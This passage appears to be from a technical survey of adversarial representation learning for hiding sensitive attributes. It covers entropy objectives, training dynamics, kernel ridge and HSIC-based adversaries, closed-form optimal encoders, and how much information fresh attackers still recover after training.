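*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) identifies another difficulty with swapped labels. In a GAN the real images stay fixed, but an encoder shared by two groups changes the representations of both. Once the encoder has made the adversary's predictions wrong, the adversary can reverse them, and the encoder and adversary oscillate.

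### When being wrong is informative

Reversing the answers works because a confidently wrong adversary's predictions still contain a lot of information. If an adversary assigns a 10% probability of being male to every man and 90% to every woman, reversing its guesses identifies everyone's gender correctly. But its log loss is 2.30, over three times the 0.693 of a coin toss, so an encoder trained to maximise this loss scores extremely well.

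Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, therefore reward the encoder for making the adversary uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the adversary gives probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$ to the $m$ possible values of the sensitive attribute, the entropy is

$$H(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i.$$

It is highest when all the values have the same probability. The adversary still minimises its ordinary log loss, while the encoder and task predictor solve

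$$\min_{\theta, \psi} \; L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log m - H(q)\right].$$

For a yes-or-no attribute, a 50% prediction has an entropy of 0.693 and a 10% prediction only 0.325, so the encoder now scores worse when the adversary is confidently wrong than when it is unsure. Tzeng and colleagues' domain confusion objective also trains the encoder towards equal probabilities. Since entropy doesn't depend on the true label, the encoder can also learn from records whose sensitive attribute is unknown.

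Maximising the adversary's entropy also changes the dynamics. In the two-number game, if the adversary turns $tw$ into a probability, an entropy-maximising encoder shrinks $t$ towards zero whether $w$ is positive or negative. With small steps, $t$ settles at zero instead of overshooting. But when $w$ is zero, the adversary is maximally uncertain whatever the value of $t$, so the encoder gets no gradient to change $t$, however revealing $t$ may be.

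Roy and Boddeti compared the two objectives in a similar game, where the encoder, adversary and task predictor had one weight each. With the predictor's weight fixed at zero, training circled the solution under the original objective and converged under the entropy objective. This was an easy test because every record had the same input, $x = 1$, so there was no information about the labels to remove. All combinations of labels were equally common, so the adversary's best prediction was 50%. That prediction also maximised entropy, so the encoder and adversary had no conflict under the entropy objective.

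For a Bayes-optimal adversary, the log-loss and entropy objectives have the same value, because its probabilities match the true proportions. This also holds when groups are unequal in size. In Adult, where 66.9% of people are men, an optimal adversary cannot predict a 50% probability of being male for everyone. Its average entropy is highest when it predicts 66.9% for everyone, which is the right target. The entropy objective therefore corrects for adversaries that are not optimal.

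The experimental evidence for the entropy objective is mixed. On the Extended Yale B photographs, the task was to recognise 38 people while hiding which of five directions the light came from. An attacker identified the direction for 40.2% of images after entropy training, against 57% for the original objective, a figure taken from an earlier paper with a similar set-up. Accuracy on identity was 89% in both cases. On Adult, the attacker's accuracy on gender fell from 67.7% to 65.5%, but always answering "male" scores about 67%. An attacker below that level has trained badly, so its score is a poor measure of how much information remains. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the encoder had to separate living things from objects without revealing the exact class. The entropy objective gave the better trade-off, but Roy and Boddeti kept only the best results from five repetitions,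 so we can't tell how often a run went wrong.

Klein and Nabi argue that using plain entropy still leaks information when an attribute has many values, such as a person's identity. Their "focal entropy" makes the adversary uncertain among the values most similar to the true one and, separately, among the rest. On Yale B, it reduced the accuracy of predicting the lighting direction to 20%, the same as guessing among five directions. But for Yale B and Adult they counted all values as similar, which makes focal entropy the same as plain entropy. The gain there must come from other parts of the method, perhaps training without an adversary at first or a second, discarded part of the representation that absorbs the sensitive information. The size of the gain is also unclear, because their table lists 57% for plain entropy on Yale B, while Roy and Boddeti reported 40.2%.

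### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct way to fix a lagging adversary is to let it take several steps for each encoder step. Jin and colleagues note that when steps are small, this is essentially equivalent to giving the adversary a larger learning rate. Their theory explains when this helps. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by moving alone, which is too strict a condition for an encoder that has to withstand whatever adversary comes next. A local minimax point instead requires that the adversary be at its local best and that the encoder be unable to gain from a small move once the adversary can respond nearby.

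One of their examples is the score $-t^2 + 5tw - w^2$ at $t = w = 0$. This point is not a Nash equilibrium, because if $w$ stays at zero, the encoder can lower the score by moving $t$ in either direction. But the adversary's best response to such a move is $w = 2.5t$, which raises the score to $5.25t^2$, so the encoder does better by staying at zero. Simultaneous gradient steps with equal step sizes spiral away from this point. They converge to it if the adversary's step size is larger than the encoder's and both are small enough.

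As the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the encoder's grows without limit, the points where training can settle are exactly the local minimax points, except when the adversary's score has no curvature in some direction. The unpenalised $tw$ game is one such exception, and training does not settle at any ratio. For every fixed ratio, there are also games in which training settles at a point that is not a local minimax point. Raising the ratio requires either more computation for the adversary or slower learning for the encoder, and a stronger adversary is more likely to saturate. Arjovsky and Bottou conclude that with the original GAN objective, the user has to choose between inaccurate gradients and vanishing ones.

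Extragradient methods counteract the rotation. Both sides take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial position, and then use those gradients to move from where they started. In the unpenalised $tw$ game, the trial step lets the update account for the coming change in $w$, and 100 updates reduce the distance from equilibrium to 0.61 of its initial value instead of increasing it to 1.64. Each update requires two gradient computations. Optimistic methods avoid most of the extra computation by reusing the previous gradient in place of the trial step.

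Extragradient steps have helped less than the theory might suggest. Sadeghi and colleagues tried them on the German credit data, where the encoder should hide a person's age. An attacker recovered age with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 87.1% after ordinary gradient training, and the spread between runs fell only from 5.7 to 4.1 points. On photographs of celebrities, both methods needed five runs to produce reliable encoders across 11 values of $\lambda$, while the exactly solved adversary needed two. Rotation is probably only part of the problem, since extragradient steps do little about saturation or the limited class of functions a small adversary can represent.

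Shugart and Altschuler propose another remedy, taking some steps backwards. In the $tw$ game, the encoder steps forwards while the adversary steps backwards, and then they swap roles. From $t = w = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, the first step moves both values to 0.9 and the second moves both to 0.99. Each pair of steps removes 1% of the distance to the equilibrium, so 100 steps reduce it to 0.61 of its starting value. Extragradient achieves the same reduction in 100 steps but needs twice as many gradient computations. A different schedule of negative steps works for games that are convex for one side and concave for the other. Two neural networks do not generally form such a game, so this does not yet provide a recipe for training encoders.

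Another fix is toRaise the gradient-reversal weight gradually so that the encoder learns its main task first, as *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (2025) does, but this adds another schedule to tune. Results from domain adaptation are mixed on whether to replace gradient reversal altogether. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) found alternating updates with swapped labels more stable in some early experiments, while *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a confusion loss slower and generally less effective than reversal.

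Several adversaries can also train at once. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) describes one design with a separate adversary for each class of image and another with an adversary for each block of the encoder. Together they can detect information that a single adversary misses, but they require training more networks and don't necessarily stop the rotation. If ten adversaries play the $tw$ game and the encoder responds to their average weight, that average follows the same widening circle as a single $w$. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and ensembles on their tweet data, and neither removed the leak completely.

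## How is an optimal adversary computed?

Ridge regression has a formula for the adversary's best weights. A second formula gives this best adversary's loss as a function of the representation alone, so the encoder can train on that loss directly.

### The ridge formula

Put the representations of $n$ people in a table $Z$, with one row per person and one column for each number in $z$. Put their values of the sensitive attribute in a list $s$. Subtract the average from every column and from $s$. This centring does the job of the regression's constant term. An adversary with weights $w$ then predicts $Zw$, and its penalised loss is

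$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert s - Zw \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. The slope of this expression is zero when

$$(Z^\top Z + n\gamma I)\, w = Z^\top s,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. If $z$ has 128 numbers, these are 128 linear equations in 128 unknowns. Any positive $\gamma$ guarantees exactly one solution, even when some columns duplicate each other.

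Substituting the solution back into the loss gives

$$J_s = \gamma\, s^\top (K + n\gamma I)^{-1} s, \qquad K = ZZ^\top.$$

The entry of $K$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the representations of people $i$ and $j$, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products.

A symmetric matrix like $K$ splits into patterns. Each pattern is an eigenvector $u_i$, a list with one entry per person. Its eigenvalue $l_i$ measures how strongly the pattern appears in the representation. One pattern might separate married people from single people, for example, and another older people from younger ones. The quantity $(u_i \cdot s)^2$ measures how closely a pattern matches gender. In these terms the loss becomes

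$$J_s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{n\gamma}{l_i + n\gamma}\,(u_i \cdot s)^2.$$

The fraction is 1 for a pattern that the representation lacks, and close to 0 for a pattern whose eigenvalue is far above $n\gamma$. If the representation contains no pattern related to gender, $J_s$ reaches its maximum, the variance of $s$. In Adult, with men coded 1 and women 0, this maximum is 0.669 × 0.331 = 0.221. The corresponding maximum for log loss is 0.635.

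The formula agrees with the two-group example from the discussion of vanishing gradients. In that example, men are at $+t$, women are at $-t$, the groups are equal in size, and $s$ is coded as ±1. There is one pattern, its eigenvalue is $nt^2$, and the loss is $\gamma/(t^2+\gamma)$.

### From inner products to a kernel

The formula depends on the representation only through the inner products in $K$. If we replace each inner product with a similarity $k(z_i, z_j)$ and centre the rows and columns of the matrix, the same formula gives the loss of a kernel ridge adversary.

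The standard version, as in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (2025), looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(z_i) - s_i\right)^2 + \gamma \lVert f \rVert^2.$$

The norm $\lVert f \rVert$ is large for functions that change sharply between similar representations. The best $f$ is always a weighted sum of similarities to the people in the data, because any other component would add to the norm without changing a single prediction on them. The weights have the closed form

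$$\alpha = (K + n\gamma I)^{-1} s.$$

In the earlier example where a linear adversary fails, two women are at $z = 0$ and two men are at −2 and 2. The linear adversary's loss stays at 0.25, the variance of gender, because the only pattern in the inner products separates the two men from each other. The Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ adds a pattern that separates the men from the women, with an eigenvalue of about 1.23. If $\gamma = 0.1$, then $n\gamma = 0.4$, the fraction is $0.4/(1.23 + 0.4)$, and the loss drops to $0.25 \times 0.4/1.63 \approx 0.061$.

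### HSIC as another weighting of the same patterns

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, measures dependence between $z$ and $s$ without predicting anything. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain it as a search for a function of $z$ and a function of $s$, each with norm 1, whose covariance is as large as possible. Without a limit on the norm, jagged enough functions would show a covariance in any finite sample, even for independent variables. HSIC squares the covariance of the best pair and adds the squares for all further, mutually perpendicular pairs. The usual estimate is

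$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{tr}(K H K_s H), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $K_s$ holds similarities between people's sensitive attributes, $H$ does the centring and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

If $s$ is a single number and its kernel is ordinary multiplication, the estimate reduces to

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\, s^\top K s = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i l_i\,(u_i \cdot s)^2,$$

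with $K$ and $s$ centred. For the four people above, this is 0.077 with the Gaussian kernel and 0 with inner products.

To compare the two measures, subtract the ridge adversary's loss from the variance of $s$. The difference is what the adversary gains from seeing $z$:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{l_i}{l_i + n\gamma}\,(u_i \cdot s)^2.$$

Both $G$ and HSIC add up the same matches between patterns and gender. HSIC weights each match by its eigenvalue $l_i$, while $G$ uses the ridge weight $l_i/(l_i + n\gamma)$, which levels off at 1. Since the ridge weight never exceeds $l_i/(n\gamma)$, the gain is at most $\widehat{\text{HSIC}}/\gamma$. When the penalty is very strong, the gain nearly equals this bound, so HSIC is roughly proportional to the gain of a heavily penalised ridge adversary. The bound is of little use when the penalty is weak. If $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, an HSIC of $10^{-5}$ still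 allows a gain of 0.1, nearly half of the 0.221 available in Adult.

A kernel is an inner product between longer lists of features computed from $z$. For a yes-or-no attribute such as gender, HSIC equals $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the squared distance between the men's average features and the women's, where $p$ is the fraction of people who are men. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) approximate the features of a Gaussian kernel with random cosine waves, compute each group's average, and project out the directions in which the averages differ. If the averages are exact, ridge regression on the projected features predicts the attribute no better than a constant guess.

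Other methods replace the adversary with an HSIC penalty on the encoder. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation in two. Training lowers HSIC with the sensitive attribute in the part that the classifier uses and raises it in the other part, so that the other part can hold the sensitive information. The method uses a Gaussian kernel because its population HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. But training on finite data generally ends at a small positive value, which can occur even when a pattern with a tiny eigenvalue strongly matches gender.

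### One training step of OptNet-ARL

Sadeghi and colleagues call their method with kernel ridge adversaries OptNet-ARL. One step goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns a batch of $b$ records into representations and scales each to length 1.
2. The program computes the Gaussian similarity of every pair, with $\sigma = 1$, and centres the resulting $b \times b$ matrix.
3. It solves one kernel ridge regression for the sensitive attribute and one for the task, both with $\gamma = 10^{-4}$. This gives the two minimum losses, $J_s$ and $J_y$.
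4. It combines them into $(1-\lambda)J_y - \lambda J_s$.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this number through the similarity matrix to the encoder, whose weights take one step. The next batch gets new regressions.

For the third step, they treat the penalty as extra data. If $a$ is the list of the adversary's coefficients, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert s - Ka \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

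with $n$ equal to the batch size. This is the same as plain least squares on $2n$ records, where the last $n$ have a target of zero. Stack $K$ on top of $\sqrt{n\gamma}\,I$ to form a matrix $M_s$, and let $P_s$ be the projection onto the space spanned by its columns. The best predictions are the projection of the targets, so

$$J_s = \frac{1}{n}\lVert s \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n}\left\lVert P_s \begin{bmatrix} s \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2.$$

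The task predictor has the same formula, with the task's labels $y$ in place of $s$. The encoder cannot change $\lVert s \rVert$ or $\lVert y \rVert$, so its problem is to minimise

$$\lambda \left\lVert P_s \begin{bmatrix} s \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2 - (1-\lambda) \left\lVert P_y \begin{bmatrix} y \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2.$$

The paper prints this last expression with $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ swapped, which appears to be a mistake because it contradicts the objective in step 4. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the printed version would put a weight of 0.1 on leakage instead of 0.9.

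The penalty $\gamma\lVert a \rVert^2$ also differs from the standard one because it applies to the coefficients instead of the norm of the function, so the fraction for each pattern becomes $n\gamma/(l_i^2 + n\gamma)$, with the eigenvalue squared. The table shows how much of a pattern's match with gender counts as leakage for a batch of 100 and $\gamma = 10^{-4}$. The eigenvalues of such a batch add up to less than 100.

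| Eigenvalue of the pattern | Standard kernel ridge | OptNet-ARL | HSIC, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

OptNet-ARL's adversary counts only 1% of the weakest pattern, although a standard adversary with the same $\gamma$ would count half of it. In OptNet-ARL, a larger batch acts like a weaker penalty. Eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to the number of records, so with 1,000 records OptNet-ARL would count 9% of the weakest pattern, while the standard percentages would stay about the same.

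### The cost of solving on a batch

Solving a system of $b$ equations takes a number of operations proportional to $b^3$. For a batch of 100, this is about a million operations, which is small compared with the computation in a deep encoder. For all 45,222 records that Sadeghi and colleagues use from Adult, it would be about $9 \times 10^{13}$ operations per step, and the similarity matrix would have two billion entries.

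Batches also make the adversary look stronger than it is. The best adversary for 100 records fits their accidental features along with the real patterns, so the average loss of these per-batch adversaries is usually lower, and never higher, than the loss of the single best adversary for all the data. In the extreme case, a linear adversary with no penalty and a representation of 128 numbers can generally fit any assignment of genders to 100 records. Its loss is then zero whatever the encoder does, and the encoder learns nothing. A gradient-trained adversary is less prone to this overfitting because it carries its weights from one batch to the next.

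Sadeghi and colleagues tried batch sizes from 2 to 4,000 on a toy problem with two-dimensional representations and saw little change above 25. An adversary can more easily fit chance patterns in larger representations, so 25 is unlikely to be a safe choice in general.

### When the adversary can stay frozen

In OptNet-ARL, step 5 does not require differentiating through the solution of a regression, even though the best coefficients change whenever the encoder does.

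Let $\phi$ stand for the adversary's weights or coefficients, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be their best values for an encoder with weights $\theta$. The minimum loss is $J_s(\theta) = \ell(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{dJ_s}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

At the best values, the slope $\partial\ell/\partial\phi$ is zero, so the second term vanishes (the envelope theorem). The program can solve for the adversary, treat the solution as a constant, and compute only the first term.

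Suppose again that men are at $+t$ and women at $-t$, with $s$ coded as ±1 and $\gamma = 0.25$. The loss is $(1 - tw)^2 + 0.25w^2$. At $t = 1$, the weight that minimizes it is $w = 0.8$. With $w$ frozen at 0.8, the slope of the loss in $t$ is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$. The exact minimum loss, with $w$ re-optimized for each $t$, is $0.25/(t^2 + 0.25)$, and its slope at $t = 1$ is also −0.32.

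OptNet-ARL meets the theorem's condition because its encoder trains on exactly the loss the adversary minimises, including the penalty on the coefficients. A gradient reversal layer computes the same first term, but at weights that are not optimal. An exact solver therefore gives training better weights at which to evaluate the gradient, but adds no new kind of information to it. In practice, a frozen neural network is a fixed function of $z$, while a kernel adversary with frozen coefficients still contains the batch's representations. With the kernel adversary, changing $z_i$ therefore alters everyone's predictions, not just person $i$'s.

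For standard kernel ridge regression, the gradient has a simple form. Let $r_i = s_i - f(z_i)$ be the adversary's error on person $i$, with $f$ and $s$ centred. Then

$$\frac{\partial J_s}{\partial K_{ij}} = -\frac{r_i r_j}{n^2\gamma}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \widehat{\text{HSIC}}}{\partial K_{ij}} = \frac{s_i s_j}{n^2}.$$

The encoder is trained to raise $J_s$ or to lower HSIC. Either way, it makes two men less similar to each other and a man and a woman more similar, provided the adversary's errors have the usual signs. HSIC gives every pair of men the same weight, whereas the ridge adversary gives a pair more weight when it predicts both people badly, so the gradient vanishes against a near-perfect adversary. The HSIC gradient doesn't vanish there, as long as the similarities still respond to changes in $z$.

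### When the gradient must pass through the solver

The theorem does not apply when the encoder's penalty differs from the adversary's loss, even if the difference is only a ridge term. For example, Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, train a network on synthetic data to tell cause from effect, and use a kernel ridge adversary to hide which family of functions generated the data. The adversary is fitted with a ridge penalty, but the encoder's objective includes only the squared error.

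In the example with $t = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the squared error alone has a slope of −0.128 once the adversary has readjusted. With the adversary frozen, the slope is still −0.32, which is 2.5 times as steep as it should be. Wang and Boddeti avoid this mistake by backpropagating through the closed-form solution. Their objective, which has $\beta$ in place of $n\gamma$, weights each pattern by $(\beta/(l_i+\beta))^2$.

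Logistic regression has no closed-form solution to backpropagate through. Ferber, Gupta and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, train it to its optimum and then differentiate the condition that defines the optimum. At the best weights, $\partial\ell/\partial\phi = 0$. If the encoder changes slightly, the adversary's weights must move so that this slope remains zero:

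$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\phi^2}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta} = 0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}.$$

This is implicit differentiation. It requires the curvature of the loss at the optimum but no record of the solver's steps, so it works with any solver.

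Suppose a logistic adversary gives each person's true gender the probability $1/(1+e^{-wt})$ and has a ridge penalty of $0.0158 \times w^2/2$. At $t = 1$ its best weight is $w = 3$, which gives the true gender a probability of 95%. Now the encoder moves the groups to $t = 1.1$. If the adversary stayed frozen, $wt$ would rise from 3 to 3.3. With refitting, the best weight falls to 2.86 because the gap between the groups is wider, so $wt$ rises only to 3.15. A gradient that ignored the refitting would overstate the effect on the adversary's confidence by a factor of about two. It would still have the right direction when the representation is a single number, but may not when the representation has many.

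Ferber and colleagues test two penalties for the encoder. The first is Roy and Boddeti's entropy penalty, which requires implicit differentiation because it differs from what the adversary minimises. The second is the adversary's log loss without its ridge term. With this penalty, the correction from implicit differentiation is due entirely to the missing ridge term, and it matters only if that term noticeably affects the adversary's weights.

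Ferber and colleagues criticise alternating methods for ignoring how the adversary will adapt to a new encoder. The criticism holds for the entropy penalty. For the log loss, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) use the envelope theorem in *Deep Concept Removal* to show that implicit gradients add nothing if the encoder and adversary use the same penalised loss. The better trade-offs that Ferber and colleagues report for log loss may therefore come mostly from training the adversary fully.

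### Penalising the adversary's weights

Klochkov and colleagues train a logistic adversary on a separate set of example images, with and without the attribute, and penalise the encoder by the squared length of the adversary's best weight vector. They reason that if the representation carries no trace of the attribute, the best weights are zero. The penalty depends on the encoder only through the solver that finds these weights, so with a frozen adversary its gradient would be exactly zero and it could not train the encoder.

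They call this penalty a heuristic, and an encoder can sometimes lower it by moving the groups further apart. In the two-group example with ridge regression and $\gamma = 0.01$, the best weight is $t/(t^2+0.01)$, which is 5 at $t = 0.1$, about 1 at $t = 1$ and 0.1 at $t = 10$. An encoder at $t = 1$ could therefore lower its penalty by increasing the distance between men and women. Klochkov and colleagues prevent this rescaling with batch normalisation, which fixes the spread of each number in the representation.

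Implicit differentiation is also computationally demanding here, because the adversaries are applied to intermediate layers with up to 800,000 numbers, for which the curvature matrix would have up to 640 billion entries. The program never builds this matrix. Instead, it does the following before each encoder step:

1. It takes several gradient steps on the adversary, each on a new batch of example images, and keeps the representations.
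2. It uses an algebraic identity, the Woodbury formula, to replace the huge system of equations with one that has as many equations as stored representations. Ten batches of 256 images would give 2,560.
3. It builds a simple function whose gradient equals that of the penalty, so that ordinary backpropagation can do the rest.

Small batches can make training unstable, which Klochkov and colleagues attribute to a poor estimate of the curvature. Taking more adversary steps takes longer, and a stronger ridge penalty may leave the adversary too weak. The gradient formula also assumes an optimal adversary, but the method applies it to a learned one, which a limited number of small steps brings only close to optimal.

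### Solving for the encoder as well

In all these methods, the encoder still learns by gradient descent and can end in a poor local solution. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, find that one calculation gives the best encoder too if the encoder, task predictor and adversary are all linear and both predictors use squared error without a penalty.

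Suppose $z$ is a single number. The regressions can rescale it freely, so only its pattern across people matters. Write this pattern as a list $v$ of length 1, and scale the centred $s$ and $y$ to length 1 too. The adversary then explains a share $(v \cdot s)^2$ of the variance in the sensitive attribute, and the task predictor explains a share $(v \cdot y)^2$ of the variance in the task. The encoder has to minimise

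$$\lambda (v\cdot s)^2 - (1-\lambda)(v \cdot y)^2 = v^\top B v, \qquad B = \lambda\, ss^\top - (1-\lambda)\, yy^\top.$$

The minimum is the lowest eigenvalue of $B$, and the best $v$ is the corresponding eigenvector. If $z$ can hold more numbers, the encoder adds an eigenvector for each further negative eigenvalue. It leaves out directions with positive eigenvalues because, after weighting, they would leak more than they contribute. If the inputs can't produce every pattern, the calculation first restricts $B$ to the patterns they can produce. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti prove that the original objective is neither convex nor differentiable, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find this solution, but a standard eigenvalue routine computes it directly.

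In the CelebA photographs, smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.45. The results below show how well the best encoders can reveal high cheekbones while hiding smiling if they can produce any pattern.

| Weight $\lambda$ on hiding | Variance explained for cheekbones | Variance explained for smiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 0.2% |
| Approaching 1 | 80% | 0% |

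Removing three quarters of the leakage discards about 5% of the task variance, and removing the rest discards another 15%. No linear method can do better, because these solutions are global optima.

The eigenvalues of $B$ also show how many numbers a representation needs. With one yes-or-no task, $B$ has at most one negative eigenvalue, so one number is enough. On CIFAR-100, where the task was to recognise 20 broad categories while hiding 100 finer ones, the calculation gave a representation of 19 numbers when $\lambda$ was small and one number when $\lambda$ was large.

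Sadeghi and colleagues use the same count to set the length of $z$ in OptNet-ARL, so $z$ is a single number for the Adult dataset. The theorem covers linear predictors and a $z$ that can take any values. They extend it to kernels by arguing that nonlinear models need no more numbers than linear ones, which is plausible but not a proof. OptNet-ARL also scales each representation to length 1. Applied literally, this scaling restricts a one-number representation to the values 1 and −1, so some of the information removal may come from that bottleneck.

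### The price of a global optimum

The number of operations in the linear calculation grows as $d^3$ for $d$ input features, which is trivial for the 14 features in the Adult dataset. But a linear encoder can do little with raw pixels. For CIFAR-100, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti started from 64 features computed by a trained network, so their encoder modifies an existing representation instead of learning one from images.

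They also give a kernel version, in which each number in $z$ is a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. This makes the encoder nonlinear, and the solution is still a global optimum, but the amount of computation is proportional to $n^3$. For the 30,163 training records they use from Adult, the matrix of similarities between records has about 900 million entries. They suggest using the Nyström method to approximate this matrix from a sample of records.

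With a Gaussian kernel and no two identical inputs, the encoder can assign any values to the training records, so the optimum on those records depends only on their labels. The inputs affect only how the encoder treats new people. An encoder that is globally optimal on the training data may therefore not be optimal for anyone else. In a toy problem and on CIFAR-100, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti could reach every adversary loss between their computed limits on training data, but not on test data.

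The adversary in this kernel version is still linear in $z$. If it used a kernel too, its similarities would depend nonlinearly on the encoder's coefficients, and the eigenvalue solution would no longer apply. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) keeps a closed form by simplifying HSIC. The simplified measure adds up squared covariances between each number in $z$ itself and all functions of $s$. It captures nonlinear relations if low-dimensional projections of the data are roughly normally distributed. For a yes-or-no attribute, though, nonlinear functions of $s$ are no more flexible than linear ones, so the measure reduces to differences between the two groups' averages of $z$.

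Random Fourier features, the same random cosine waves that KINDER uses, reduce the computation. With $m$ waves, the large matrices are $m \times m$ instead of $n \times n$, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of records.

Akbari and colleagues instead keep a full kernel on $z$ and give up the closed form for the encoder. Their method trains a sequence of encoders by gradient descent, each one lowering HSIC with the sensitive attribute. Between encoders, it solves an eigenvalue problem that makes task information easier to find without making the sensitive attribute more visible. They expect a single optimisation to end in a poor solution because the two goals compete.

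## How much do attackers recover after each kind of training?

Most of the evidence concerns learned adversaries. Several groups have attacked encoders trained against them and recovered much more of the targeted information than the adversary did in training. Few experiments compare learned and exactly solved adversaries directly, and those that do favour exact solving less clearly than their main results suggest.

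### What fresh attackers found in tweets

The adversary's 49.0% and the attacker's 56.0% come from one of four experiments by Elazar and Goldberg. The main task was to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and the information to hide was its author's race, gender or age group. The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word and turns it into a list of numbers. The adversary and the attacker each had one hidden layer of 300 units. Each experiment used at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing.

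Race was the easiest attribute to recover. Its labels are estimates based on writers' locations and wording, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only those with over 80% confidence, so the text contains strong clues to the label. A network trained directly to predict race was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age.

The adversary finished near the chance level of 50% in all four experiments. Fresh attackers did better:

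| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training | Share of leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage in the best case and about a sixth in the worst, though the adversary's own score was similar in both.

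The shared architecture rules out a class gap, and Elazar and Goldberg also checked for a sampling gap. If the encoder had learned to hide race only on its own training tweets, attackers would fail on those tweets, so they trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. In the sentiment experiment, these attackers reached 62.2%, higher than the 56.0% on the original test tweets. On 166,000 new tweets, the figure was 59.7%. The optimisation gap is therefore the most likely explanation.

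Strengthening the adversary did not reliably lower the attacker's accuracy. In the sentiment experiment, Elazar and Goldberg widened the adversary's hidden layer to as many as 8,000 units, and the attacker scored between 56.2% and 58.1%. With $\lambda = 3$ the attacker's accuracy rose to 60.2%, and with $\lambda = 5$ the network no longer learned sentiment. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but two or three did no better than one, and with ten the network could not learn sentiment. The standard error on 10,000 tweets is half a point, and repeated training runs would add more variation, so the smaller differences may be noise.

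Some changes worked better for the other attributes. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 54.1%, and a single adversary with 500 units reduced it on age from 57.3% to 54.3%. But making the adversary larger did not always help. An adversary with 5,000 units left accuracy on age at 60.2%, slightly above the result with no adversary.

Restarting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start before the encoder began to respond were sensible attempts to close the optimisation gap, but neither improved on the other methods. These methods don't bring the adversary to its optimum at every encoder step, so their failure isn't evidence against exact solving.

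Attackers recovered race more accurately when it was correlated with sentiment in the training data. Their accuracy was 73.5% without adversarial training and 60.6% after training with a single adversary. Wider adversaries raised it to between 63.8% and 69.4%, and only the group of five adversaries lowered it, to 58.6%.

Leakage also varies between individual authors, which an average of 56% doesn't show. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random starts and trained an attacker each time. For 776 tweets, at least nine of the ten attackers identified race correctly. If every attacker had an independent 56% chance on every tweet, we would expect only about 270 such tweets in 10,000. The consistently classified tweets tended to contain rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to lose their association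 with one group.

### An attack that only rescales the numbers

When an attacker fails to recover an attribute, the representation may still contain it, just as it may when the training adversary fails. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) trained encoders on Adult with Roy and Boddeti's entropy objective. The representation had eight numbers, and the adversary had one hidden layer of 50 units. A fresh attacker with the same architecture as the adversary could not predict gender from the representation.

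After standard scaling, a routine step that subtracts the average from each number and divides by its standard deviation, an attacker with the same architecture could now predict gender well. The attack also worked on Adversarial Forgetting, which trains a mask to blank out parts of the representation.

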